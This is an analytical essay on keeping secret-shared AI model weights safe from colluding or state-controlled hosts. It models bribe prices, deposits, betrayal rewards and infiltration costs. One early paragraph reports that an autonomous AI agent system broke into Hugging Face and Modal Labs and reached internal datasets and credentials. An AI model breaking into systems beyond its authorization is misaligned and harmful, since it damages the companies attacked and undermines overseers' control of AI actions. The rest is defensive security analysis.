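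Multichain's statement supports the claim about control. According to Blockworks' *Multichain*, the team said all the node servers ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account. Chinese police had detained him in May and confiscated his computers, phones and hardware wallets. It remains unclear who made the July transfers, but anyone with access to that account could use every key, however many nodes the system nominally had. The court awarded the claimant nearly $2.2 million, but the transfers had already left the company with hardly any assets.

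These two cases don't indicate how often thresholds fail, because bridges that work as intended attract little attention. They do show that the number of keys can differ from the number of people who control them. The same attacker can also breach companies with different owners. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that in July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke in to the company, which hosts AI models, and reached some internal datasets and service credentials. Fortune (2026) confirmed that the agent, which was OpenAI's, had also accessed systems at Modal Labs.

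### When the count leaves no margin

Worst-case planning works best with many hosts, but most of the private-inference systems that rely on non-collusion have two or three. With two hosts, the threshold can be at most two, so no threshold keeps the weights secret from an attacker who controls both. The developer therefore has to assume that an attacker could control at most one. Justifying that limit means explaining why the two hosts will never act together, so the plan still depends on the non-collusion assumption.

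With three hosts, the left-hand side of Hirt and Mularczyk's formula can be at most two, which allows for one host that leaks or two that stop, but not one that cheats. With two hosts, it can be at most one, which allows for one that stops but not one that leaks. Hosts can exceed these limits with help from the developer, or by accepting that one of them can prevent the others from getting an answer, but neither method keeps the weights secret if all the hosts pool their shares.

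Knowing the hosts individually helps a little. Fitzi and colleagues give an example in which three parties can tolerate an attacker who either reads the first party's data or takes full control of the second or the third. Earlier protocols tolerated only an attacker who read one party's data. A developer could use this if it trusted one host never to cheat. But it would still have to explain why the attacker could not get two hosts at once.

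If each host independently has a 5% chance of turning hostile, the chance of theft with two hosts and a threshold of two is 0.25%, about the same as with the seven hosts in four jurisdictions and a plain threshold of five. If both hosts answer to the same state, the chance is 5%. Using three independent hosts that must all take part reduces the chance of theft to about 0.01%, but any one of them can stop the service, and there is a 14% chance that at least one will.

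Adding hosts leaves a developer more room for error in estimating how many could be corrupted, but it still has to assume that some would refuse to sell. If an attacker with enough money could buy any host, then in the worst case all seven of seven hosts are corrupted, and no threshold is safe. A developer that plans for four corrupted hosts has assumed that at least three would refuse. It can defend that number by pointing to the hosts' owners, their governments and the security of their systems, but for a company that stays honest only while that is profitable, it also has to know how much an attacker would offer.

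## How a few hostile hosts change the price of collusion

An attacker who controls two of the seven hosts needs three more shares, which he can try to buy. Even if the companies that hold those shares fear penalties as much as ever, the theft costs him less than it would cost someone who controls no hosts, because he has fewer companies to pay.

### What five shares cost

A rational host that sells its share for cash never receives the model, so its gain is simply the price. It refuses any offer below p × L, the chance that the developer finds out multiplied by what the host then loses. If t hostile hosts give the buyer their shares, he has to pay only m − t rational hosts, and the total price is

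(m − t) × p × L.

The figures below are invented, because nobody has published real ones for weight hosts. The threshold is five of seven hosts, the chance of detection is 10%, and a host loses $2 billion if the developer catches it. Each rational host therefore asks for $200 million. The weights are worth V = $700 million to the buyer. The last two columns use the earlier 5% chance that a host turns hostile, first for seven independent hosts and then for hosts grouped into four jurisdictions, where all the hosts in a jurisdiction turn hostile together.

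| Hostile hosts | Hosts to pay | Total price | Chance of at least this many (independent) | Chance of at least this many (grouped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | $1 billion | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | $800 million | 30% | 19% |
| 2 | 3 | $600 million | 4.4% | 10% |
| 3 | 2 | $400 million | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 1 | $200 million | 0.02% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0 | Nothing | 0.0006% | 0.26% |

With no hostile hosts, the buyer would have to pay $1 billion for something worth $700 million to him, so he doesn't try. With one, the price is still too high. With two, he pays $600 million and gains $100 million.

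Under the jurisdiction grouping, the chance that penalties stop working is 10%, about 38 times the chance that five hosts are hostile. A developer who checks the threshold and the penalties separately could easily miss this danger. Both checks would pass, because two hostile hosts are well short of five and no buyer with these preferences would pay for five shares.

Penalties protect the weights as long as

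m − t > V / (p × L).

The right-hand side is 3.5 in this example, so penalties work only if at least four hosts still want payment. If it were below 1, penalties would work even with four hostile hosts, because paying a single rational host would cost more than the weights are worth, while above 5 they would fail even with no hostile hosts. The incentive view and the worst-case view can therefore each be right, depending on this ratio.

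### Why the price can fall faster

The table uses a 10% chance of detection however many hosts the buyer pays. If the main risk is that a paid host will expose the theft, paying fewer hosts also lowers that chance. Suppose each paid host has a 2.1% chance of exposing the theft, so paying five gives a 10% chance of detection, and hostile hosts never expose it. With one hostile host, the chance of detection falls to about 8.1%, each of the other four asks for $162 million, and the total is $647 million. One hostile host is then enough to make the theft profitable. With two, the total price falls to $368 million.

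Hosts' prices will also differ, and the buyer can choose the cheapest hosts. If the seven hosts ask for $50 million, $100 million and so on, up to $350 million, the average is still $200 million, but the cheapest five cost $750 million instead of $1 billion. If the most expensive host is hostile, the buyer needs only the four cheapest, for $500 million, whereas a hostile host that would have been the cheapest saves the buyer only $50 million. A developer therefore gains little from including one host with an enormous amount to lose, because the buyer can buy from the others.

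He can do so because there are two more hosts than he needs, but altruistic hosts take away this choice. If two hosts are hostile and two are altruistic, he needs all three of the others, and each can hold out for part of his $100 million profit. Negotiations may break down, but the lowest price the three would accept is still $600 million. A third altruistic host makes the theft impossible at any price.

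### Deposits large enough to allow for hostile hosts

The developer can increase L by requiring each host to put down a deposit, which it forfeits if it pools its share and the developer finds out. If the deposit is all that a host stands to lose, it must exceed

V / (p × (m − t)).

For the $700 million model, this is $1.4 billion per host with no hostile hosts, $2.3 billion with two and $7 billion with four. The developer doesn't know which hosts are hostile, so it has to ask all seven for the larger sum.

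Few companies would agree to this. If tying up money costs a host 5% a year more than the deposit earns, a $2.3 billion deposit costs about $117 million a year. Together, the seven hosts would want about $817 million a year, which is more than the weights are worth to the buyer. A host that already stands to lose $2 billion in business would need to deposit only about $330 million to allow for two hostile hosts, but $5 billion to allow for four.

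Improving detection may be cheaper than raising the threshold. With two hostile hosts, raising the detection probability p from 10% to 12% brings the price of collusion to $720 million, just above what the buyer would pay. Raising the threshold to six brings it to $800 million but makes the service less reliable.

A company won't pay more for stolen weights than it expects to earn from them, or than it would cost to train a similar model. A state may want the weights for its military or intelligence service, so their value to it isn't limited by what they could earn commercially. If it values them at $5 billion, the required deposit is $10 billion per host with no hostile hosts and $16.7 billion with two. Its budget and the cost of getting the weights some other way still limit what it will pay, but the developer is unlikely to know either figure. A state is also the most likely buyer to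 control some hosts already, so a high V and a high t will tend to occur together.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh proved a similar limit for blockchains. Once a coalition is large enough to push through two conflicting decisions, a penalty with any fixed cap will not deter it if the prize is big enough. They conclude that a protocol must also reward members for betraying the coalition.

### Rewards for betrayal when some attackers are hostile

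The SNARE protocol has 5f + 1 participants, at most f of them Byzantine. In the main example, 20 of the 101 validators are Byzantine and each block is worth $10 million. If 45 rational validators join the 20, a deposit of about $11,500 from each validator is enough to break up the coalition. The largest coalition this version of the protocol can handle has 74 members, and breaking it up requires a deposit of $48,000 from each validator.

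These sums are small because so many attackers leave evidence. At least 61 validators must sign two conflicting decisions, and the protocol takes all their deposits. With a coalition of 65, three betrayals are enough to stop the attack. One of the three betrayers, chosen at random, receives a reward of 60 deposits, and the other two lose their own. On average a betrayer gains about 19 deposits, or $222,000, which is what each of the 45 rational members would get if they split the $10 million equally.

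The Byzantine members take no share of the prize in this calculation. If all 65 attackers were rational, each would get only $154,000, and a deposit of about $8,000 would be enough. Having 20 Byzantine members raises the required deposit by 44% because, as with model weights, fewer attackers split the same prize.

Naderi and Gramoli's STAKE protocol tolerates just under a third of participants being Byzantine and needs only slightly more than a third to be honest. Each participant locks up a stake s and keeps other spendable coins, ℓ. To spend those coins twice, attackers must cut groups of honest participants off from one another. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, Naderi and Gramoli put the chance of a successful double spend at r², so a rational attacker expects to gain r²ℓ.

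Suppose the protocol catches f Byzantine attackers and k rational ones betray them. The betrayers divide the Byzantine stakes, so each receives at least fs/k, and each also avoids losing its own stake. Betrayal is the better choice if

s(1 + f/k) > r²ℓ.

With r = 10% and equal numbers of Byzantine and rational attackers, the stake must exceed 0.5% of the coins a participant can spend. With only one Byzantine attacker, it must be nearly 1%. More Byzantine attackers make betrayal more attractive because their stakes pay for the reward.

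Hostile hosts can also offer bribes. If they give the rational attackers everything they steal, each rational attacker expects to gain r²ℓ(1 + f/k). Naderi and Gramoli observe that Byzantine participants gain more power to bribe as their share grows. But the reward for betrayal grows by the same factor, so the effects cancel and the required stake is r², or 1%, whatever the values of f and k.

The bribes in this result are limited because they come only from stolen coins. The limit disappears if somebody has another reason to pay. Suppose a participant has $1 million to spend and a $10,000 stake, in a coalition with equal numbers of Byzantine and rational attackers. Betraying the coalition earns him $10,000 and saves his $10,000 stake, while cheating with bribes is worth $20,000 on average, so he is indifferent. If a state adds $50,000 of its own money to the bribes, he cheats.

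### Evidence that somebody knows the secret

SNARE and STAKE can take a hostile participant's deposit because that participant has signed contradictory messages. A hostile host that gives away its share signs no such messages, so it will probably keep its deposit, which then can't fund anyone's reward. For model weights, hostile hosts therefore make theft cheaper without making betrayal more profitable.

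*Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) instead proposes using knowledge of the secret as evidence of collusion. Every participant leaves a deposit in escrow. A participant who reports collusion gets a reward, and all the others lose their deposits. This puts the colluders in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by reporting the collusion, regardless of what the others do. The framework assumes that every participant is out for profit.

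*Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) also allows for malicious participants, and is the closest published model to a mixed group of weight hosts. The first party to prove that it knows something about the secret wins a reward, and all the others pay a penalty. If at least two of the parties needed for collusion are rational, only one of them can report first. The one that expects to be slower refuses to collude because it would have to pay the penalty.

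In the running example, this works with up to three hostile hosts. With four, the attackers need only one rational host. That host has no rival in the race to report the collusion, so it can pool its share, report and collect the reward.

Three hostile hosts is a better result than the single one in the price example, because an informer who knows the secret is certain to expose the theft. *Economically Viable Randomness* (2020) describes a scheme that gives an informer everything the players have deposited and protects a prize worth up to a third of that total. At that rate, protecting a $700 million model would require a deposit of about $300 million from each of seven hosts, compared with $1.4 billion when the chance of detection is 10%.

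The scheme relies on at least one player having to reconstruct the secret before anyone can steal the prize. That player then decides whether to steal or inform. A hostile host that reconstructs the secret has no interest in informing. The same problem arises when companies sell their shares to an outside buyer. The buyer then has the weights, but the companies can't prove that they know the secret because they received only money. Gong and colleagues deter only collusion in which some party learns something about the secret, and their guarantee doesn't obviously extend to a rational host that sells without learning anything.

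A developer could hide evidence of collusion in the secret itself. Mangipudi, Lu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow*, for a service whose rational or malicious agents jointly hold messages until an agreed condition is met. If the agents unlock a message early, one or more of them can take the deposits of all the others. The design combines watermarks with multi-party computation. Mangipudi and colleagues say it makes collusion much harder but doesn't fully solve the problem.

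A simple version for model weights would be to secret-share the key to the hosts' deposits along with the weights. Hosts would then hesitate to sell their shares, because the buyer could empty their accounts. But the buyer would also get the deposits of the two hosts that refused to sell. If each host deposited $1.4 billion, the seven accounts would hold $9.8 billion, far more than the model is worth to the buyer. He could repay the five sellers' deposits in full and still have $2.8 billion left.

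### False accusations

Proof that somebody knows the weights does not identify the five hosts that pooled their shares, so colluders can blame innocent hosts. Gong and colleagues calculate that their first mechanism can penalise up to n − m parties that did not collude, or two in the running example.

This can turn a penalty into a reason to collude. Suppose five hosts pool their shares, one of them reports it, and the developer gives that host the other six deposits. The group loses four deposits and gains six. If each deposit is $1.4 billion, the five hosts can share a profit of $2.8 billion at the expense of the two that stayed honest. The developer can prevent this by limiting the reward to four deposits. In SNARE, the reward is likewise always less than the attackers' total loss. Such a limit doesn't help if four of the five hosts are hostile and don't mind losing their deposits, because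 the fifth still collects the reward.

The weights may also leak from the developer. A hostile host that got a copy this way could prove that it knew the secret and have the other hosts punished for a theft they didn't commit. Gong and colleagues designed their mechanism for secrets such as signing keys. A developer needs its weights for research and further training, so more people are likely to have access to them than to a signing key.

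The second mechanism avoids false accusations by allowing only certain groups to reconstruct the secret. In one example, seven parties form seven permitted groups of three, and every pair belongs to exactly one group. If two colluders come forward, anyone can work out who the third was. No innocent party is penalized as long as at most two parties are malicious. But the mechanism reliably deters collusion only if no party is malicious, and three absent parties can stop the service.

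It would suit the running example even less, because the groups of five overlap so much. At most three of the 21 groups could be permitted, and at least one host would belong to every permitted group and so could stop the service on its own.

False accusations also lower the price of a share. If a host refuses to sell, the buyer can ask others, so the theft may go ahead anyway. If the host would then have a 4% chance of being blamed despite refusing, selling raises its risk of punishment by only six percentage points, from 4% to 10%, so its price falls from $200 million to $120 million. With one hostile host, the other four shares cost $480 million instead of $800 million. A hostile host can lower prices this way by threatening to accuse any company that refuses to sell.

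*Breaking the Secret* (2026), which deals with collusion among robots and other physical agents, requires informers to put down a deposit, which they lose if their report proves false. This should discourage a company from falsely reporting a competitor, but a host whose government will cover the loss can still afford to make false reports. If the developer responds by demanding stronger evidence, some true reports will fail too, and p will fall.

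Colluders can also punish the hosts that report them. In *Breaking Omertà*, Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) consider colluders who sign a contract of their own, under which anyone who informs on the group loses a second deposit. They proved that no reward scheme works against every such contract, even if informers are anonymous and the evidence identifies every colluder. A large enough second deposit will always keep the group silent. Under their own reward scheme, five colluders would each need a second deposit of roughly four times what they had deposited with the developer, or about $5.6 billion if the first deposit was $1.4 billion.

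This is a strong result for the incentive view, but Kelkar and colleagues assume that all the players are rational. They compare the colluders' contract to the Mafia's threats against members who talk to the police. A state that controls two hosts could threaten the other three with arrests or the loss of their business in its territory, without anyone having to post $5.6 billion.

### What penalties still achieve, and what would settle the matter

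Someone who defends the incentive view can accept all of this and still want penalties, because if hosts had nothing to lose, a buyer with two hostile hosts could get the other three shares for almost nothing. With the penalties in the example, the buyer must pay $600 million, which deters anyone who values the weights at less than that, probably including most criminals and many companies.

The buyer also has to persuade three companies to commit a serious crime, and any of them may report him. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one reports him is 49%, compared with 67% if he had to approach five. Hostile hosts improve his odds, but the plan is still risky because he could easily be exposed before the theft begins.

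How much this helps depends on V / (p × L), and nobody has good estimates of the three quantities. If V is between $200 million and $5 billion, p between 5% and 20%, and L between $1 billion and $4 billion, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.25 to 100. One rational host would be enough to protect the weights at a ratio of 0.25, but even seven would not be enough at 100.

A developer could narrow some of these ranges. To estimate p, it could secretly arrange for five hosts to pool the shares of a worthless model and see whether auditors or the other two hosts noticed. It should also ask hosts what they think p is, since a penalty deters them only if they expect to face it. To estimate L, it could look at how much business suppliers have lost after betraying a client. Records of court orders, changes of ownership and past break-ins would give some idea of how often hosts turn hostile, and whether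 several do so at once.

V is harder to estimate. Kelkar and colleagues contrast services that hold cryptocurrency for their customers, where a designer can estimate what colluders would gain, with services that generate random numbers, where the gain is hard to estimate in advance. Model weights are more like the second case because their value depends on what the buyer does with them. Reports from hosts that turned down offers would help, since each offer gives a lower limit on what that buyer was willing to pay. Designers would learn much less from these reports about a state that makes no offers because it already controls the hosts it needs.

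## Whether state-controlled and ideologically driven hosts can be deterred

Every hostile host makes the remaining shares cheaper to buy, so a developer would gain a lot by deterring even one. If state-controlled and ideological hosts are Byzantine, the developer cannot count on any penalty to stop them. But they may be rational hosts with aims other than profit. In that case, fear of exposure or retaliation might deter a state much as fear of a lawsuit deters a company.

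Whether a host can be deterred depends on who decides to give up the share. A government decides for a company it owns. In a private company under a government order, the managers decide, but the government has changed what they stand to lose. If a spy copies the share, the managers make no decision.

| Host | Who decides | What they value | Penalties that might work | Can other hosts tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
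| State-owned | The government | Military and economic advantage, standing abroad | Sanctions and other retaliation | Yes, unless the ownership is secret |
| Private, under legal compulsion | Managers | Profit and staying out of prison | Fines, unless the state repays them | They can read the law but may never see the order |
| Infiltrated by a state | A spy and his handlers | Money, safety or a cause; for the handlers, intelligence | Prison for the spy, retaliation against the state | No, and the host's managers can't either |
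| Led by conviction | The host's leaders | Their cause | Losing what they need to pursue it | They may know its opinions but not its plans |

### State-owned hosts

A state-owned host pays fines with public money, and a government that wants the weights for its military may consider a fine a small expense. Sanctions or a break in diplomatic relations would hurt more, but only another government can take those steps. A developer cannot promise them in a contract and may not know whether its own government would act.

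The developer may not know that a state owns the host. RAND cites Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The purchase gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries over many decades. Judged by its incentives, a Swiss company whose whole business depended on trust would have looked like an excellent host.

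Two states also acted as one attacker in this case. In the earlier example of seven hosts in four jurisdictions, such an alliance raised the chance of theft from 0.26% to about 5%.

Crypto AG's owners had an easier task than a state that owns one weight host, because that state would still need four more shares. The case also doesn't show that states ignore penalties. The two agencies that owned the company hid their ownership, presumably because they would have lost the intelligence and been embarrassed if exposed.

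### Private hosts under legal compulsion

The law can force a company to hand over its share even if the company wants to protect it. Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, adopted in 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help, and Article 16 lets their staff enter restricted places and take files. In *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, the Government of Canada also interprets Chinese law as giving citizens a duty to cooperate.

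Anyone who obstructs the agencies faces a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Article 29 sets similar penalties for leaking state secrets about intelligence work. A developer's contract might require hosts to report any request for their shares, but a Chinese host that did so could break this law.

Article 25 promises compensation to organisations that lose property by helping. This affects the developer's penalties directly. Suppose a host expects a punishment worth R if it refuses an order, and compensation C if it obeys and the developer then catches it. It refuses only if

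p × (L − C) > R.

With the earlier figures of a 10% chance of detection and a $2 billion loss if detected, an uncompensated host expects to lose $200 million by obeying the state. If the state repays $1.8 billion of that loss, the expected loss falls to $20 million. If the state repays all of it, even a trivial punishment for refusing is enough to make the host obey.

The host is rational throughout this calculation, but the state now bears the penalty. If the state takes shares from three hosts and the developer catches either all three or none, the state faces a 10% chance of a $6 billion bill, or $600 million on average. That might deter a government that only wanted to save its companies the cost of training a model. It's unclear whether Article 25 would cover damages awarded by a foreign court, since the article leaves the details to other regulations.

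The law establishes a duty to help, but we can't tell from it how often the agencies use that duty or whether they would use it to obtain model weights. The law also forbids the agencies to exceed their powers and gives people a right to report abuses. A developer could reasonably treat all its Chinese hosts as a group that one attacker might control, without assuming that one already does.

Hosts in countries other than China might also have to cooperate with the state. RAND notes that governments may require suppliers by law to undermine their customers' security, or may make secret agreements with them. It cites Carnivore, a wiretapping tool that the FBI used with court authorisation in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as an example of access that an organisation's own leaders might approve. A wiretap on internet traffic is much narrower than an order to hand over a share, but a developer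 would still have to examine the law in every country where it has a host.

A government can also seize shares by force, without going through the legal process. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and, according to RAND, held employees who resisted at gunpoint. No contractual penalty would have changed what those employees did. But an armed raid is hard to miss, so the developer could have the other hosts replace their shares and erase the old ones, which would make three shares seized this way useless to the state.

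### Infiltrated hosts

A state that can't give a host orders can recruit someone who works there. RAND describes agents who bribe employees, threaten their families or train their own candidates for sensitive jobs. A state can also gain influence over the whole organisation through an investment that looks innocent, then use that influence to arrange access for a partner it chooses.

Penalties on the host company don't deter the spy, but they give the company a reason to look for him. Suppose better security would cut the chance of infiltration from 5% to 2%. If the company would lose $2 billion whenever a spy took its share, it should be willing to pay up to $60 million for the better security. If the developer discovers only one such theft in ten, the security is worth only $6 million to the company.

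To retaliate, a victim must know which state was responsible. RAND points out that recruiters can pretend to work for anyone, so an employee who reports a recruitment attempt may accuse the wrong country. A state that recruits under a false identity can expect to escape retaliation even when its operation fails, which makes it much harder to deter than one that sends soldiers.

Hosts can make infiltration harder by dividing control among their staff. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that after Edward Snowden's leaks, the US National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data. If each of a host's ten administrators has a 1% chance of being a spy, the host has a 9.6% chance of employing at least one spy but only a 0.4% chance of employing at least two. The real benefit would be smaller,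 because a spy can help recruit a colleague.

### Hosts led by conviction

Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. RAND reports that her recruiters chose her because she opposed American policy towards Central America. The prospect of prison did not deter her, and her employer took years to discover her, even though its work included finding spies.

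Montes was an employee working for a foreign state, so her case involves infiltration as well as ideological conviction. She also cared about being punished, or she would not have hidden her spying for so long. A host whose leaders shared a cause could go further than she did, since nobody above them would be watching. They might also want to publish the weights, and would then need to avoid discovery only until publication.

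It is harder to say which convictions are dangerous. Someone who believes that everyone should have the model has a reason to pool his share with other hosts' shares. Someone who wants to slow AI development has a reason to delete his share, which threatens availability, but little reason to give the model to more people. But RAND warns that recruiters can invent a scheme that fits an employee's beliefs, so even an opponent of AI might help steal a model if he thought the theft would slow its developers.

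A host convinced that the weights must stay secret would refuse any bribe, which makes it altruistic in the sense used here. Penalties and bribes have little effect on hosts committed to leaking or protecting the weights, so a developer that avoids all hosts with strong convictions would lose some of its most reliable ones.

Penalties can still deter an ideologically driven organisation if it needs money, staff or a legal licence to continue its other work. A charity with a 50-year programme has more to lose than a group formed to release one model. The developer can partly judge how much a host has to lose from its history, but can't be sure how the host's leaders would weigh their other work against a single chance to publish the weights.

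### Why a designer might still call them all Byzantine

In the BAR model, a node with unknown aims is Byzantine, even if it is rational. Governments keep secret how much they want the weights, how much they fear being caught and how likely they think they are to be caught, so the developer has little to base a penalty on.

AI Frontiers argues that if the US ran an AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, its rivals would consider "nearly any effort" to infiltrate it justified. This prediction is about a hypothetical government programme that could change the balance of power, so it is hard to extend to every commercial model. It is more plausible for a model that several governments expect to have military value.

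A developer that treats a state as unlimited accepts a higher risk of interruption in exchange for protection it may not need. In the earlier table for seven hosts in four jurisdictions, for example, requiring six shares instead of five lowered the chance of theft by about 0.24 percentage points and raised the chance of an interruption by about 4.5 points. Requiring the sixth share is worthwhile if a theft would be more than 19 times as bad as an interruption.

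Suppose that fear of retaliation halves each jurisdiction's chance of turning hostile, from 5% to 2.5%. Six shares are then worth requiring only if a theft would be more than 39 times as bad. A permanent leak of a frontier model could easily be worse than that, so in this example the developer should require six shares whichever side is right. Deterrence matters more to the decision when protection is expensive, such as when the developer would have to exclude every host in a country where it has most of its customers.

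### Rational protocol design

*Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) offers a formal alternative to the unlimited attacker. It describes a two-player game in which a designer publishes a protocol, and an attacker then studies it and decides which parties to corrupt. The uncorrupted parties follow the protocol, so they are altruistic in BAR terms.

The attacker earns γₚ if he breaks privacy and γ꜀ if he makes the result wrong, and pays γ$ for each party he corrupts. His expected payoff is

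γₚ × (chance of breaking privacy) + γ꜀ × (chance of a wrong result) − γ$ × (expected number of corrupted parties).

A protocol is secure in this sense if the best attack earns no more than an attacker could earn with a perfectly trustworthy party doing the whole computation. In that case, corrupting anyone would waste money, so the attacker would do best not to attack and would earn nothing.

One protocol keeps everything private while fewer than half the parties are corrupt, and still gives correct results when more are. With seven parties, the attacker must corrupt four to learn anything he shouldn't. If the secret is worth less to him than four corruptions cost, he corrupts nobody. The designer doesn't have to assume a limit on how many parties the attacker could corrupt, an assumption that worst-case planning requires. The result holds only if the attacker chooses his targets before the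 protocol starts.

For some computations, no protocol is secure once the payoffs are high enough. With seven parties, this happens if breaking privacy is worth more than the cost of corrupting four parties and falsifying the result is worth more than the cost of corrupting three. The designer can still look for the protocol that is least rewarding to attack. In a two-party example, Garay and colleagues choose at random which party receives the result first. If either kind of breach is worth $10 million and corrupting a party costs $3 million, this limits the attacker's expected profit to $2 million.

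For stored weights, the idea implies that an attacker who needs m shares will stay away if the weights are worth less to him than m corruptions would cost him. This resembles the earlier condition for buying shares, but γ$ is the attacker's whole cost, including agents' salaries and the retaliation he expects as well as any bribes.

That cost can differ between hosts. The general definition gives each set of parties its own cost, although Garay and colleagues mostly use a single figure per party. Applied to hosts, the general definition is an adversary structure with a price for each set of hosts. Suppose the state with authority over hosts A, B and C can take all three shares for $5 million, and each foreign host costs it $150 million. Five shares then cost it $305 million. A developer that assumed $150 million for every host would put the cost at $750 million and wrongly conclude that a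 model worth $700 million was safe.

Most of these results need only bounds on the payoffs, so a developer could use them knowing just an upper bound on how much a state values the weights and a lower bound on what each corruption costs it. This weakens the argument for calling the state Byzantine, but someone who thinks states will make nearly any effort would deny that a useful upper bound exists.

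The game is also zero-sum, meaning that the designer loses whatever the attacker gains. Leaks of weights are not zero-sum, because an activist who publishes a model may gain only satisfaction while causing enormous harm. The arrangement that is least rewarding to attack may therefore not be the one that minimizes harm from a leak. Garay and colleagues leave non-zero-sum games to future work.

### How much it helps to know an attacker's preferences

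Groce, Katz and colleagues (2012), in *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, worked out how knowing an attacker's preferences helps a designer. Several parties must agree on a 0 or a 1, and if all the honest parties start with the same number, they must end with it. One attacker controls some of the parties and ranks three outcomes: the honest parties agree on 0, agree on 1, or disagree.

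Ordinarily, consensus is impossible if half the parties or more are corrupt. But if the designer knows that the attacker likes disagreement best and agreement on 0 least, there is a protocol that works however many parties the attacker controls. Every party announces its starting number over a broadcast channel. If all the announcements match, that number is the result, and otherwise the result is 0. If the honest parties all start with 1, the attacker can spoil the match only by causing agreement on 0, so he announces 1 as well.

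The benefit depends on what the designer knows. The table gives the largest number of corrupt parties that seven parties can tolerate without a trusted setup, such as a reliable list of public keys.

| What the designer knows | Corrupt parties tolerated |
|---|---|
| The attacker's full preferences | 6 |
| Only that he likes disagreement least | 3 |
| Only that he likes disagreement most | 2 |
| Nothing | 2 |

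If the developer knows nothing about a rational attacker's aims, that attacker is equivalent to an ordinary malicious one. This partly settles the dispute, because "Byzantine" and "rational with other aims" are two ends of a scale, and a host's place on it depends on how much the developer knows about its aims. Some knowledge doesn't help, however. Learning that the attacker most wants the outcome the protocol should prevent does not improve the worst-case guarantee.

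The method works because the protocol can produce a result that the attacker dislikes. A developer has fewer options against a thief who already has the weights. It could threaten to publish the model. Publication would hurt a state that wanted to be the only one with a copy, but it would please an activist who wanted everyone to have the model, so the developer would first need to know which of them it faced. Few thieves would believe the threat, since carrying it out would release the weights that the developer was trying to keep secret.

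Groce and colleagues also found that a rational attacker may accept a bad result in one part of a system to get a better result overall. A standard way of building consensus out of separate broadcasts fails because an attacker may disrupt a broadcast even when doing so would make no sense on its own. A developer could similarly misjudge a host by looking only at the hosting contract. A state might let its company lose $2 billion in hosting business if the weights gave the state an advantage in a war.

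### What attacks on hosts would cost a state

RAND's research on weight theft gives some idea of a state's resources. It defines five categories of attacker by what each can bring to a single operation (reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026).

| Category | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
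| OC2 | Professional hacker | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal group, or an insider with far fewer resources | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Foreign intelligence agency | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable states, for top priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Even these states have to choose their targets, which supports the view that they weigh costs. However, the budgets for OC4 and OC5 operations are part of how those levels are defined, not measurements of what stealing a share would take.

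A state would probably rather infiltrate hosts than buy shares at $200 million each. If it runs a $10 million operation against each of the seven hosts, and each operation has an independent 50% chance of success, it has about a 23% chance of getting at least five shares. For weights worth $700 million, the expected gain is about $159 million, and the operations cost $70 million. If better security lowers the chance of success at each host to 20%, the chance of getting at least five shares falls to 0.5%, and the expected gain falls to about $3 million. A state that weighed costs against gains would then look for another way to get a model.

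The example leaves out retaliation, which would raise the cost, and the savings from repeated operations. RAND stresses that states build reusable tools and networks of agents, so each further operation costs much less than the first. If all seven hosts run the same software, one unknown flaw might give an attacker access to all of them, for far less than $10 million per host.

Buying shares would strain some states' budgets. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. Three shares at $200 million each would cost $600 million, which is most of the higher estimate and more than the lower one. Penalties that raise the price of a share can therefore stop some states from buying shares, but they don't stop those states from hacking.

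When RAND's experts scored the feasibility of each kind of attack, they considered whether the costs and dangers would deter the attacker. RAND expects a military takeover of a facility to provoke significant retaliation, and notes that investigators can often trace an armed break-in through the people who carry it out. Deterrence is most credible against these conspicuous attacks. A state that takes shares from companies on its own territory runs little risk of retaliation or of being traced, and RAND warns that organisations in countries whose intelligence services operate this way will find it much harder to secure their weights.

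An ideologically driven host doesn't fit any of RAND's categories. OC3 includes insiders, but RAND means employees who must get past their organisation's defences. The leaders of a host can simply order someone to copy its share, so for them γ$ is close to zero in money, and the only deterrent is the punishment they expect.

### When the hosts are states

Governments could also hold the shares themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. It argues that no such country can afford to keep up alone, and that relying on American or Chinese models would expose it to data theft or a sudden loss of service. A partnership of seven states could split its model's weights so that no member could use the model without the others.

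Each member would already have access to the model, so it would want a complete copy mainly to escape joint control. It might want to use the model for a military purpose the others would reject, or to keep using it after leaving the partnership. The members would at least know who the other hosts were and which were allies, whereas a developer would not know the secret owners of a private company.

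No court could reliably collect damages from a state, so the main penalty would be exclusion from later models. Abecassis and colleagues include a projection that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. Seven states splitting that cost equally would each pay about $940 million. If the others expelled one for leaking its share of the weights, and it then had to train a comparable model alone, it would pay about $5.7 billion more, a larger penalty than all but a few companies face.

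Exclusion is a much weaker deterrent against a group large enough to steal the model. If five of the seven states pool their shares, they can continue the partnership without the other two. Each would then pay $1.32 billion for the next model instead of $940 million. The two excluded states would lose far more than the five that broke the agreement.

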